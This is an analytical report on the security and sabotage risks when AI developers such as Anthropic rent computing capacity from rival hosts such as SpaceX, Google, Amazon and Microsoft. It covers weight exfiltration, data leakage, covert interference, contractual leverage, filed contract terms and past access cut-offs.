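# Security and sabotage risks when AI developers run their models on a rival's hardware

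## Which developers run on rivals' machines, and what a host can reach

Most developers of advanced AI models need more computing capacity than they own, so they rent it. The company that owns or operates the data centre and its chips is the host, and the developer that rents them is the tenant. In several of the largest arrangements, the host also develops models that compete with the tenant's. Such a rival host controls the machines that hold the tenant's most valuable property. The security questions are what it could copy, read, alter or withhold, and whether the tenant could prevent or even detect this.

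In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took the entire computing capacity of a rival's data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. The site belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which had acquired Musk's AI company xAI that February, and with it the Grok models, which compete with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Colossus 1 would add more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) within the month.

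By 3 June, the date of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's deal had expanded to cover about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus II. SpaceX had already disclosed in the first version of the filing, which Willison (2026) excerpted on 20 May, that it was training its next flagship model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, but at Colossus II its work shares a complex with Grok 5's training, and SpaceX did not explain in its summary of the agreements how it keeps the two apart.

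### Who hosts whom

Anthropic rents from four competitors at once. Besides SpaceX, its May announcement listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, another with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for 5 gigawatts, starting to come online in 2027, and a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia that includes capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI has trained and served its models on Azure for years, and in 2025 it added Google's cloud to help run ChatGPT.

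Google is both a host and a tenant. It develops the Gemini models and designs its own AI chips, yet in June 2026 it agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) notes that this was SpaceX's second such agreement with an AI competitor within weeks. SpaceX also provides capacity to Cursor, which makes AI coding software. In *SpaceX*, the investor's newsletter robonomics also names Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, as a customer from July 2026.

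The table lists the main arrangements as of late 2026. Training sets a model's parameters, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

| Tenant and host | Host's competing models | Host's stake in the tenant | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SpaceX | Grok | Not known | Inference at Colossus 1; not known at Colossus II |
| Anthropic on Google | Gemini | 13.4%, non-voting | Probably both; split not known |
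| Anthropic on Amazon | Nova | 14.6%, non-voting | Both; split not known |
| Anthropic on Microsoft | MAI | Shareholder; size not known | Not known |
| OpenAI on Microsoft | MAI | About 27% in October 2025 | Both |
| OpenAI on Google | Gemini | None known | Inference; training not known |
| Google on SpaceX | Grok | Not known | Not known |
| Cursor on SpaceX | Grok | Option to buy the company, then a merger agreement | Probably both |
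| Reflection AI on SpaceX | Grok | Not known | Not known |

The evidence for the last column is thin. Anthropic wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, but did not specify there which host does which task. The evidence for Amazon is stronger, because Anthropic named it its primary training partner in November 2024. For Colossus 1, Anthropic promised more capacity for Claude's paying subscribers, which means inference, but it did not rule out training there. In the filed wording of the Google deal, which robonomics reproduced, SpaceX did not disclose what Google would do with the chips or which site would house them.

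The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it could convert them all into shares. Microsoft bought shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. Lichtenberg does not list SpaceX among the buyers in that sale, but SpaceX may own shares from another source. A tenant can also own part of its host. Google reportedly owned about 6% of SpaceX before SpaceX's own IPO (robonomics).

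A host that owns shares in its tenant has some reason not to harm it. At the flotation price Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion, so an incident that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would have cost Google nearly $15 billion on paper. That potential loss is a fair deterrent to crude sabotage, but a much weaker one to quiet information-gathering, which doesn't affect the share price and might help Gemini. The shares also give neither host nor tenant oversight of the other, since the class of stock that Amazon and Google hold has no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners".

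SpaceX's financial interest in its tenants is mainly rent. It now makes more than half its money by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic told investors that its hosts Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it finds the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

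### What a tenant puts on the machines

A trained model is mostly a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. A program combines the weights with an input, such as a question, to compute an output. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model and nearly all the value of the training that produced it.

A training run begins when the tenant loads its data and training program into the data centre's storage. The program spreads the weights, which start out as random numbers, across the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) attached to thousands of chips. Each chip processes a small batch of data and calculates how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors. The chips exchange these corrections over the internal network, apply them and begin the next step. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the current weights, to storage so that the run can resume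 after a breakdown. In later stages, the model often produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and the program adjusts the weights again. Producing these answers is inference, so a modern training run includes a good deal of it.

An inference service is simpler. The tenant copies the finished weights from storage into the memory of a group of chips. When a user's request arrives over the network, a routing program passes it to one of these groups, which computes the answer piece by piece and sends it back. Many groups run in parallel, each with its own copy of the model, and need little coordination.

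Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but a hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model would need at least 25 H100s. A site with 220,000 chips could hold thousands of copies.

Limiting a rival's site to inference does not protect a tenant's weights, because the finished weights have to be there for as long as the service runs, along with users' questions and the model's answers. It does keep the rest of the tenant's research away from the host: the training data, the training program, the unfinished models and the methods that connect them. Weight theft matters less to Reflection AI than to Anthropic, because a developer that publishes its weights has little to lose from their theft after release. Tampering and loss of capacity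 would still hurt Reflection AI.

### The layers a host controls

Someone else may run the layers beneath the tenant's own programs. The lowest is the building, with its locks, cameras and racks, and whoever runs it decides who can touch a machine. Power and cooling determine whether the machines run and how fast. The network connects the chips to one another and the site to the outside world. Its operator can see how much data flows and when, even if the tenant encrypts it.

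Firmware is the low-level software built into chips, circuit boards and network devices. It starts the machine and manages the hardware before the tenant's software loads, so the tenant's software depends on it. The host software runs above the firmware and can include the operating system, the programs that divide one physical machine among several customers, and the systems that schedule work and manage storage. The host's staff can reach all these layers. Technicians replace failed parts by hand, and administrators log in remotely to make updates and repairs.

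How much of this the host controls depends on the kind of rental. A tenant that rents whole machines installs its own operating system and all the software that runs on it. The host still controls the building, the power, usually the network, and often the firmware and remote-management equipment. A managed cloud service is more convenient for the tenant, but the host also runs the software that starts the tenant's programs, stores its files and checks who may log in. In either kind of rental, the tenant can regain some control by using trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

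SpaceX calls its contracts with Anthropic "Cloud Services Agreements" and lists GPUs, conventional processors, storage and networking among what it provides. A reader can't tell from this description which company administers the operating system or holds the keys to the storage. For a security assessment, this is probably the most important missing fact about the Memphis sites.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers. Sales through their marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic disclosed that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", which a host can learn from its sales records without inspecting the chips.

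Anthropic has built its own software to decide which work runs on which chips and at which provider. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the software lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. It could also help Anthropic keep sensitive work away from a host it trusts less, though the company has not said it uses the software this way. Once a job arrives at a site, the software does not change the host's control over the layers beneath the job.

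### Four threats

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or data out of the system that holds them. To copy weights, an attacker must reach them where they are readable, in memory, in storage or on the links between chips. Host software, firmware and physical access by staff can all help an attacker do this. Encrypting storage gives only partial protection, because ordinary chips need the weights unencrypted to compute with them. A developer in its own building can also monitor and restrict what leaves over the network, but at a rival's site the rival may run that network.

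Data leakage means the host learns something confidential about its tenant, whether or not it copies a file. To read users' questions or the tenant's program code, the host needs access through its software or staff. But it may be able to learn how busy the tenant is, or when it starts a large training run, just from the network and power readings it collects anyway. Anthropic warned investors about this milder kind of leakage. Forlini quotes its statement that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs that "could inform their competitive strategies".

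SpaceX has an agreement with Cursor, and told investors that it expects access to Cursor's records of how programmers work, including their prompts and software design decisions, to improve the training of Grok. Cursor entered that collaboration openly, but a host that could read the same kind of records from an unwilling tenant would have the same use for them.

Covert interference is deliberate, hidden tampering by the host that slows, degrades or alters the tenant's training or inference. To slow the work, the host needs control of power, network, firmware or host software, and it may have all of these. Changing what a model learns or answers is harder, because the host has to reach the data or calculations through firmware, host software or physical access. Interference is difficult for the tenant to identify because large clusters also malfunction on their own. SpaceX's own engineers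 reportedly struggled with Colossus 1, and a tenant that found the site slow would have to rule out several innocent explanations before suspecting its host.

Leverage is bargaining power from being able to withdraw, delay or reprice computing capacity. It depends on the building, the power, the network connection and the contract. The host doesn't need to see what the tenant is computing, so encryption doesn't protect against it. SpaceX told its investors that the structure of its agreements lets it reallocate capacity to its "own internal initiatives if needed in the future". Anthropic warned its investors that the cloud companies might prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, including competitors in which they have invested. A host can create this pressure openly and without meaning harm, simply by running short of chips.

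### Why developers accept a rival as host

Anthropic went to SpaceX because it had run out of capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Subscribers were running into usage limits. Building a new data centre would have taken too long. SpaceX, citing an industry benchmark, says a 100-megawatt site takes about two years to build from scratch, and Colossus 1, which was three times that size, already existed.

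It is less clear why SpaceX had Colossus 1 to spare. One explanation is that demand for Grok never grew enough to fill the site. Axios quotes an analyst who says this and cites a report that SpaceX was using only 11% of its chips' potential, but adds that weak demand, inefficient use or both could explain the figure. The other explanation is that SpaceX could not make the site work for its own purposes. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of an ageing network, mismatched chips, and delays in the connection between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away.

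Colossus 1's mix of chips makes it inefficient for training. It contains roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. These Nvidia chips run at different speeds, and all the chips in a training run must finish a step before the next one can begin, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Inference has no such requirement, so the same site could suit Anthropic's service much better than Grok's training. Tom's Hardware took this analysis from Mirae Asset Securities, which is also listed as an underwriter of SpaceX's share sale and so has an interest in making the rental look sensible for both sides.

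The technical account better explains why SpaceX gave up Colossus 1 first. It does not explain Colossus II, which uses a single generation of chips and where SpaceX trains Grok itself. The price of scarce capacity seems a sufficient reason there. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a June letter in which SpaceX assured the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the machines Anthropic uses, given the "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". The shortage that drives a tenant to a rival also makes the tenant easier to replace, which gives the host more leverage.

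Anthropic has since started a programme called Anthropic Direct to depend less on competitors. It will lease data centres from partners that secure the land and power and manage the sites, as Forlini describes. Those partners would still be hosts, with staff in the building. Anthropic also still needs rivals' machines. In November 2026 Musk said that it might seek another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is more than thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1.

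Evidence about the four threats comes from contracts and regulatory filings, past cases of cut-off, theft and tampering, and official and independent threat assessments. Engineers have also measured the overhead of protective hardware, and laboratory researchers have attacked it with physical access to the machine. Other sources include theoretical work on whether a tenant could detect tampering with its model, and proposals for using shared data centres to let rival developers check on each other. We begin with the contracts because they set out what host and tenant have promised each other.

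## What contracts, filings and public promises say

SpaceX and Anthropic have not published their contracts with each other, so outsiders have to rely on the summaries each company wrote for investors before selling shares to the public. These summaries are better evidence than a press release or a post on X, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties. But investors mostly want to know how much money will change hands and how soon the payments could stop, so the companies described price, duration and exit terms in some detail and barely described security.

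### One deal in two sets of filings

SpaceX described the deal first, in a prospectus that Willison excerpted on 20 May 2026. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. By 3 June, SpaceX had added that neither company could give notice until after an initial three-month period.

Payments over the full term would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The binding commitment was far smaller, because if either side had given notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would have owed about six months' rent, or at most $7.5 billion. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, gives the signing date as 3 May, so the first three months ended in early August and 90 days' notice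 would have ended about 1 November.

Instead, Anthropic and SpaceX enlarged the deal. Anthropic disclosed the new terms in its registration statement of 26 October, and Cape Fear Advisors quotes the main passages. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. It expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, and from then on it will pay about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the June rate. Two agreements now have separate lock-in periods, ending in January and March 2027. Once an agreement's lock-in period ends, either company may cancel it on 90 days' written notice.

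Anthropic did not give the exact days, so the exit dates are uncertain by up to a month. If the first lock-in ends on 1 January, notice given that day takes effect on 1 April. If it ends on 31 January, the date is 1 May. The same calculation for the second agreement gives a date between 30 May and 29 June. Either company could therefore leave one agreement in April 2027 or soon after, and both by the end of June. This assumes that neither may give notice during a lock-in. If the contracts allow early notice, the first agreement could end in January.

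The agreements' final end date may also have moved. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the payments would not reach $120.5 billion until the second half of 2029. Either the agreements now run past May 2029, or the "up to" figure includes money that Anthropic does not expect to spend.

Anthropic amended its filing twice in November. The 2 November version kept the lock-in periods and the 90-day exit, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The 10 November version repeated the $120.5 billion total and the monthly fee, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (凤凰网, 2026).

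SpaceX's other large contracts have similar terms. Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, and the 90-day exit clause takes effect after 31 December 2026. If SpaceX had not supplied the chips by 30 September, Google could, after a month's grace period, have terminated the contract or taken fewer chips for a lower fee. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has described such a remedy for late delivery in their deal. Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for capacity at Colossus II, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026).

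| Agreement with SpaceX | Monthly fee at full rate | Runs to | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on the June terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | About 1 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, on the October terms | About $3.1 billion for both agreements | 2029, month not known | April 2027 for one, end of May 2027 for the other |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | End of March 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | 2029 | 90 days after notice; initial period not known |

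These commitments are short for such large sums. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs and does not build rival models, sells most of its capacity under multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, which the customer must pay whether or not it uses the machines. OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave, in March 2025, was worth up to $11.9 billion over about five years. A customer with such a contract owes more but has a firmer claim to the machines.

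### Why the contracts stayed private

US securities rules require a company to file the full text of a contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it, even when the contract is an ordinary sale. On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it did not have to.

In a letter quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX gave two reasons why it did not consider itself substantially dependent on its agreement with Anthropic. First, if Anthropic left, the capacity could "easily be redeployed" to other customers or used for SpaceX's own models. Second, either company could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which SpaceX considered incompatible with substantial dependence. SpaceX added that it had negotiated for the termination clause partly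 to have this flexibility.

SpaceX did not file the agreements. If it had, outsiders could have read what they say about confidentiality, staff access and liability, except for any passages SpaceX was allowed to redact. Its legal ground for not filing them was the 90-day exit, which also gives SpaceX much of its leverage over Anthropic.

SpaceX had an obvious interest in saying it could easily redeploy the capacity, but later events partly support the claim. Google signed four days after the letter and Reflection AI followed within the month, so there were buyers. The suggestion that SpaceX could use the machines itself is less convincing for Colossus 1, given the network and chip problems that Constantin describes. The sums have also grown since June, and SpaceX would need more than three new customers of Google's size to replace $3.1 billion a month.

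### Who depends on whom

SpaceX's quarterly reports attribute a share of its revenue to "Customer B", a buyer of computing power, and do not name Anthropic. That share was 19.5% in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5%, or about $5.03 billion, in the third. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg, citing one person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic on 29 October. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond.

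The figures make it very likely that Customer B is Anthropic. Customer B paid about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, between Anthropic's June and December rates, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering machines. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic disclosed that it received $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the same quarter, but it did not name the supplier.

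SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic will increase if the contracts run as planned. Anthropic would pay $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That would be about 43% of SpaceX's revenue if Google also pays its full fee and the rest of SpaceX's revenue stays at its third-quarter level. Only one other customer accounted for more than a tenth of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, at 16.6%, and that customer may be several government agencies counted together.

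Rental income has already changed how SpaceX treats its own AI work. Its AI division lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter and made its first profit in the third, according to Stanciuc and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Udinmwen reports that Musk told engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs, and that he sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator. For now, SpaceX seems to put rental income ahead of some of its own models.

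Anthropic's dependence is harder to measure. It spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on short-term computing power. If nearly all of the short-term power came from SpaceX, then SpaceX received about half of that quarter's spending. Anthropic told investors that short-term power costs it significantly more than the equivalent under its multi-year contracts, so SpaceX's share of the capacity would be smaller than its share of the spending.

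Anthropic would also struggle to replace SpaceX's machines quickly. The chip designer AMD is due to supply a first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, and the data centre company TeraWulf about 400 megawatts from late 2027. Much of the rest is uncertain, because about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027, but SpaceX's right to give notice begins at least six months earlier. A sudden exit would therefore probably hurt Anthropic most in spring and summer 2027.

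In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could exploit the cancellation clause by cancelling and then offering a new contract at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). He assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would slow the construction of data centres, making existing ones more valuable. Musk replied that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, because its revenue would fall if computing power became plentiful and cheap.

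At two to three times the current price, Anthropic would owe between $6.2 billion and $9.3 billion a month, more than its average monthly revenue of $5.65 billion in the third quarter. Even if revenue grows substantially by spring, Anthropic would probably cut back its service before paying that much for one supplier's machines. Double the current price could still be a plausible market price, since Google pays about $8,400 per chip per month, compared with about $3,850 under Anthropic's June terms, although Google may be getting newer chips.

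A smaller demand is more plausible. SpaceX could ask for a price rise of a fifth, or for some of the chips back to train Grok, and Anthropic might well agree rather than turn customers away. Anthropic could likewise press for a discount if other suppliers had chips to spare. Musk told an investment conference that month that SpaceX was getting $50 billion a year in revenue for an investment of $35 billion, which suggests it could afford to cut its price to keep a large tenant. The exit clause favours the host when chips are scarce and the tenant when they are plentiful. In late 2026 it favours SpaceX, although a complete break would be very expensive for SpaceX too, because it would lose a third of its revenue.

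### Musk's statements and the filed terms

Musk's personal intentions matter more than those of most chief executives, because he was due to hold about 82% of the votes in SpaceX after its share sale. His public remarks about Anthropic have also changed quickly. He called its models "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, then leased the company a data centre in May.

On the day the companies announced the lease, Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide computing power to AI companies that took the right steps to make their systems good for humanity. He added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" from a customer whose AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

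No filed term matches that condition. In its summary of the agreements, SpaceX mentioned termination on notice and the possibility of reallocating capacity, but not harm. The passages of Anthropic's filing that describe the exit do not mention harm either. The unpublished contracts may still contain such a condition, perhaps in a clause on acceptable use. It would add little to SpaceX's power to leave, since SpaceX can already do so without giving a reason. But it might let SpaceX take the machines back at once instead of in 90 days, which would be far more dangerous to Anthropic. The only public evidence for a right to immediate recovery is Musk's post.

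On 28 May Musk described the deal as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". Taken literally, this means neither side could give notice until about 30 October, and the earliest exit would be in late January 2027. Under the terms SpaceX filed six days later, the earliest exit was about 1 November 2026. The two accounts agree only if Musk's 180 days included the notice period. Anthropic's October terms have since replaced both.

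Musk added that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, and that SpaceX might need the machines back if computing power became "super tight". In June he wrote that the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. These remarks deserve more weight than his others because they fit the filed right to reallocate capacity, and because he was telling prospective shareholders the unwelcome news that a large source of revenue might not last. However, the remarks also suited SpaceX's argument to the SEC.

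Musk's most reassuring statement came in July, after a user on X said that he could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to. Musk replied, "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly". News reports have overstated this. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), a French report, summarises it as a vow not to sabotage Anthropic, though Musk did not use the word sabotage. Star-Telegram's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* prints the full text and dates it to 10 July, but it must be slightly older, because Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) quoted it on 9 July.

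The promise restricts withdrawing computing capacity, but allows it if Musk thinks Anthropic can survive the loss. It does not cover copying the model, reading users' data or tampering with the work. Anthropic probably could not enforce it in court.

Musk supported the promise with examples of how his companies treat competitors. Tesla opened its patents and charging network to other carmakers, and SpaceX launches competitors' satellites without charging them more. The launches are the closest precedent, since competitors trust SpaceX not to misuse their valuable property. But stealing a satellite's design would be much harder than copying a file, and the owner would notice a missing satellite. Begeek notes that Musk has been aggressive towards other rivals, citing his lawsuit against OpenAI.

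Reports emerged in November that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after the middle of 2027, when it could first be out of both agreements. According to 凤凰网, Musk answered that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite to happen. Within two weeks he was saying that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts. Both remarks help SpaceX's bargaining position. Before a renegotiation, SpaceX has good reason to appear relaxed about losing Anthropic and to mention how much more capacity Anthropic wants.

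### Ownership, access and liability

Only one filed term bears directly on copying. SpaceX told investors that Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, its models and related data, including the intellectual property. If SpaceX copied Claude's weights without permission, it could not claim that hosting them gave it any right to them. Anthropic could sue for breach of contract and probably for theft of trade secrets.

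Ownership does not determine who can see the data. SpaceX's summary does not cover the storage keys, the separation of Anthropic's work from Grok's, which SpaceX staff may log in to the machines, or whether Anthropic may inspect the site. Anthropic's May announcement covers capacity and higher usage limits but none of these points. The full contracts may cover them all in detail, and a company of Anthropic's size would be careless not to insist that they do.

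The large cloud companies' published terms suggest what such clauses usually contain. Amazon's standard customer agreement bars Amazon from accessing or using a customer's content except to provide or maintain the service, or to comply with the law. Google's cloud terms bar Google from training AI models on customers' data without their permission. Microsoft commits to processing customers' data only to provide its services and for a short list of related business purposes.

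The ban on training is especially relevant between rivals. A developer can improve its own model by training it on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. To collect those answers, it normally has to pose as a customer and send large numbers of questions. A host that could read its tenant's traffic would have the same material without sending any questions. According to Begeek, Musk acknowledged during his case against OpenAI that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

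These standard terms make an exception for "maintaining the service", which can cover many kinds of access because a host may need to touch a customer's content to repair a fault or move the content to another machine. The terms also cover customers' files more fully than they cover what a host learns from running its own equipment.

Customers mostly check compliance indirectly, through reports from independent auditors whom cloud companies hire to examine their security controls. These audits can show that a company has sensible rules about staff access and generally follows them. However, they rely heavily on records that the company supplies, and an auditor looking for carelessness may miss something that senior managers are deliberately hiding.

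Amazon's standard terms let it suspend a customer immediately if it decides the customer's use poses a security risk, and end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. Amazon's and Google's standard agreements cap most damages at roughly what the customer paid in the preceding year. The caps have exceptions, and a court might refuse to apply a cap to deliberate theft.

Developers as large as Anthropic and OpenAI negotiate their own contracts, so the standard terms may not apply to them. They may have won longer notice, higher damages or a right to inspect, or they may have accepted worse terms to get the chips sooner.

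Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and has a legal right to much of OpenAI's technology. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. The companies listed model weights and architecture separately from research, and Microsoft also keeps its rights to those.

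Theft of the weights by the host is a smaller worry with OpenAI and Microsoft than with Anthropic and SpaceX, because Microsoft has little reason to steal what its licence lets it use. Microsoft could still put its own needs first when capacity is short, or misuse the data of OpenAI's customers, which the licence does not cover. Because a licence is limited in scope and time, a host might also be tempted to keep or use something outside those limits. Microsoft got its access through many years of investment in OpenAI, and Anthropic has announced no similar arrangement with SpaceX.

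### How far a contract can restrain a host

Contracts protect a tenant best against acts the tenant can see. If SpaceX wants its machines back, Anthropic should get 90 days' warning, which is enough time to move its software and weights elsewhere but not to build a new data centre. If SpaceX fails to deliver capacity it has promised, Anthropic will know immediately and can demand its money back or go to court. A contract can also make leaving expensive. SpaceX's original agreements with Cursor entitled Cursor to $10 billion in fees if SpaceX gave up its option to buy the company. Judging by its letter to the SEC, SpaceX can leave its deal with Anthropic without paying a comparable fee.

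A contract can also discourage hidden acts, because a host that is caught has a lot to lose. Anthropic and Google together are due to pay SpaceX about $48 billion a year, and both would presumably leave if SpaceX stole a tenant's model. SpaceX's executives could also face prosecution. But even a severe penalty deters only in proportion to the chance that the tenant finds out. If SpaceX put that chance at one in two, its expected loss would be $24 billion of a year's rent. At one in a hundred, it would be about $0.5 billion, less than half of what its AI division lost in the second quarter.

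Compensation is also a weak remedy. If SpaceX's contract capped liability as standard cloud terms do, Anthropic could recover at most about $37 billion, a year's rent at the full rate. That is roughly 3% of Anthropic's value at its flotation, which was $1.1 trillion judging by the price of Google's stake. Money would not undo the harm, because a court can order a company to delete a stolen model but cannot easily confirm that no copy remains.

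Some of what a host learns would be difficult to prohibit. Begeek points out that SpaceX's engineers could learn how to build and maintain data centres suited to a fast-growing AI developer just by doing their job well for Anthropic. A confidentiality clause can forbid them to pass on documents, but it can hardly stop them from using their experience when they next build a cluster for Grok.

The main difficulty with hidden copying is proving it. Anthropic would need evidence that someone had read the weights, and much of that evidence would be in the host's door records, administrator login records and network logs. A contract can oblige the host to hand these over, but a host willing to steal a model would probably also be willing to alter them.

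## Cases of cut-off, theft and tampering

No one has publicly reported a rival host copying a tenant's weights or sabotaging its work. This is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI has used Microsoft's machines since 2019 and Anthropic has used Google's since 2023. A theft at Microsoft or Google would probably have involved several employees, any of whom might later have talked. SpaceX's record is much shorter, as it began hosting Anthropic only in May 2026.

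But a lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft or tampering has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing, and tampering can look like an ordinary malfunction. A tenant that found out might also keep quiet, because a public accusation could end its access to the machines and alarm its own customers. Lawfare noted, in an analysis of AI companies that might learn from their customers' data, that reputational risk may not deter a company that expects to go undetected.

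The absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. As an example with invented numbers, if someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a host has already copied a tenant's weights, and a 20% chance that such a theft would have become public by now, hearing nothing should lower the 10% only to about 8%. For an act that always becomes public, such as shutting down a tenant's machines, hearing nothing would lower the figure to zero.

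The nearest known cases involve other relationships, such as a model supplier and its customer, or an employer and its staff.

### Cutting off a competitor

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude. Windsurf made a coding tool that relied on other companies' models, and OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf got less than a week's notice before losing nearly all its capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf, which announced the loss itself, could still get some capacity through third parties, but not enough to meet demand.

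Within days Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the reported purchase was the main reason, saying it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned limited computing capacity, but this can't be the whole explanation. The American Bazaar reported that competing coding tools, including Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to the newer Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. Windsurf's users could reach Claude Sonnet 4 only with their own Anthropic access key.

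OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, which had led Anthropic to cut off Windsurf's access to Claude, then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, took over the rest of the company, as *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* describes. Windsurf regained access to Claude under Cognition.

In late July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. The move became public on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-5. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through Anthropic's commercial programming interface to compare it with its own models at coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract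 breach*. In Crouse (2025), *Claude API Controversy*, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the use as ordinary benchmarking and safety work. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety work, so the practical effect of the ban is hard to judge.

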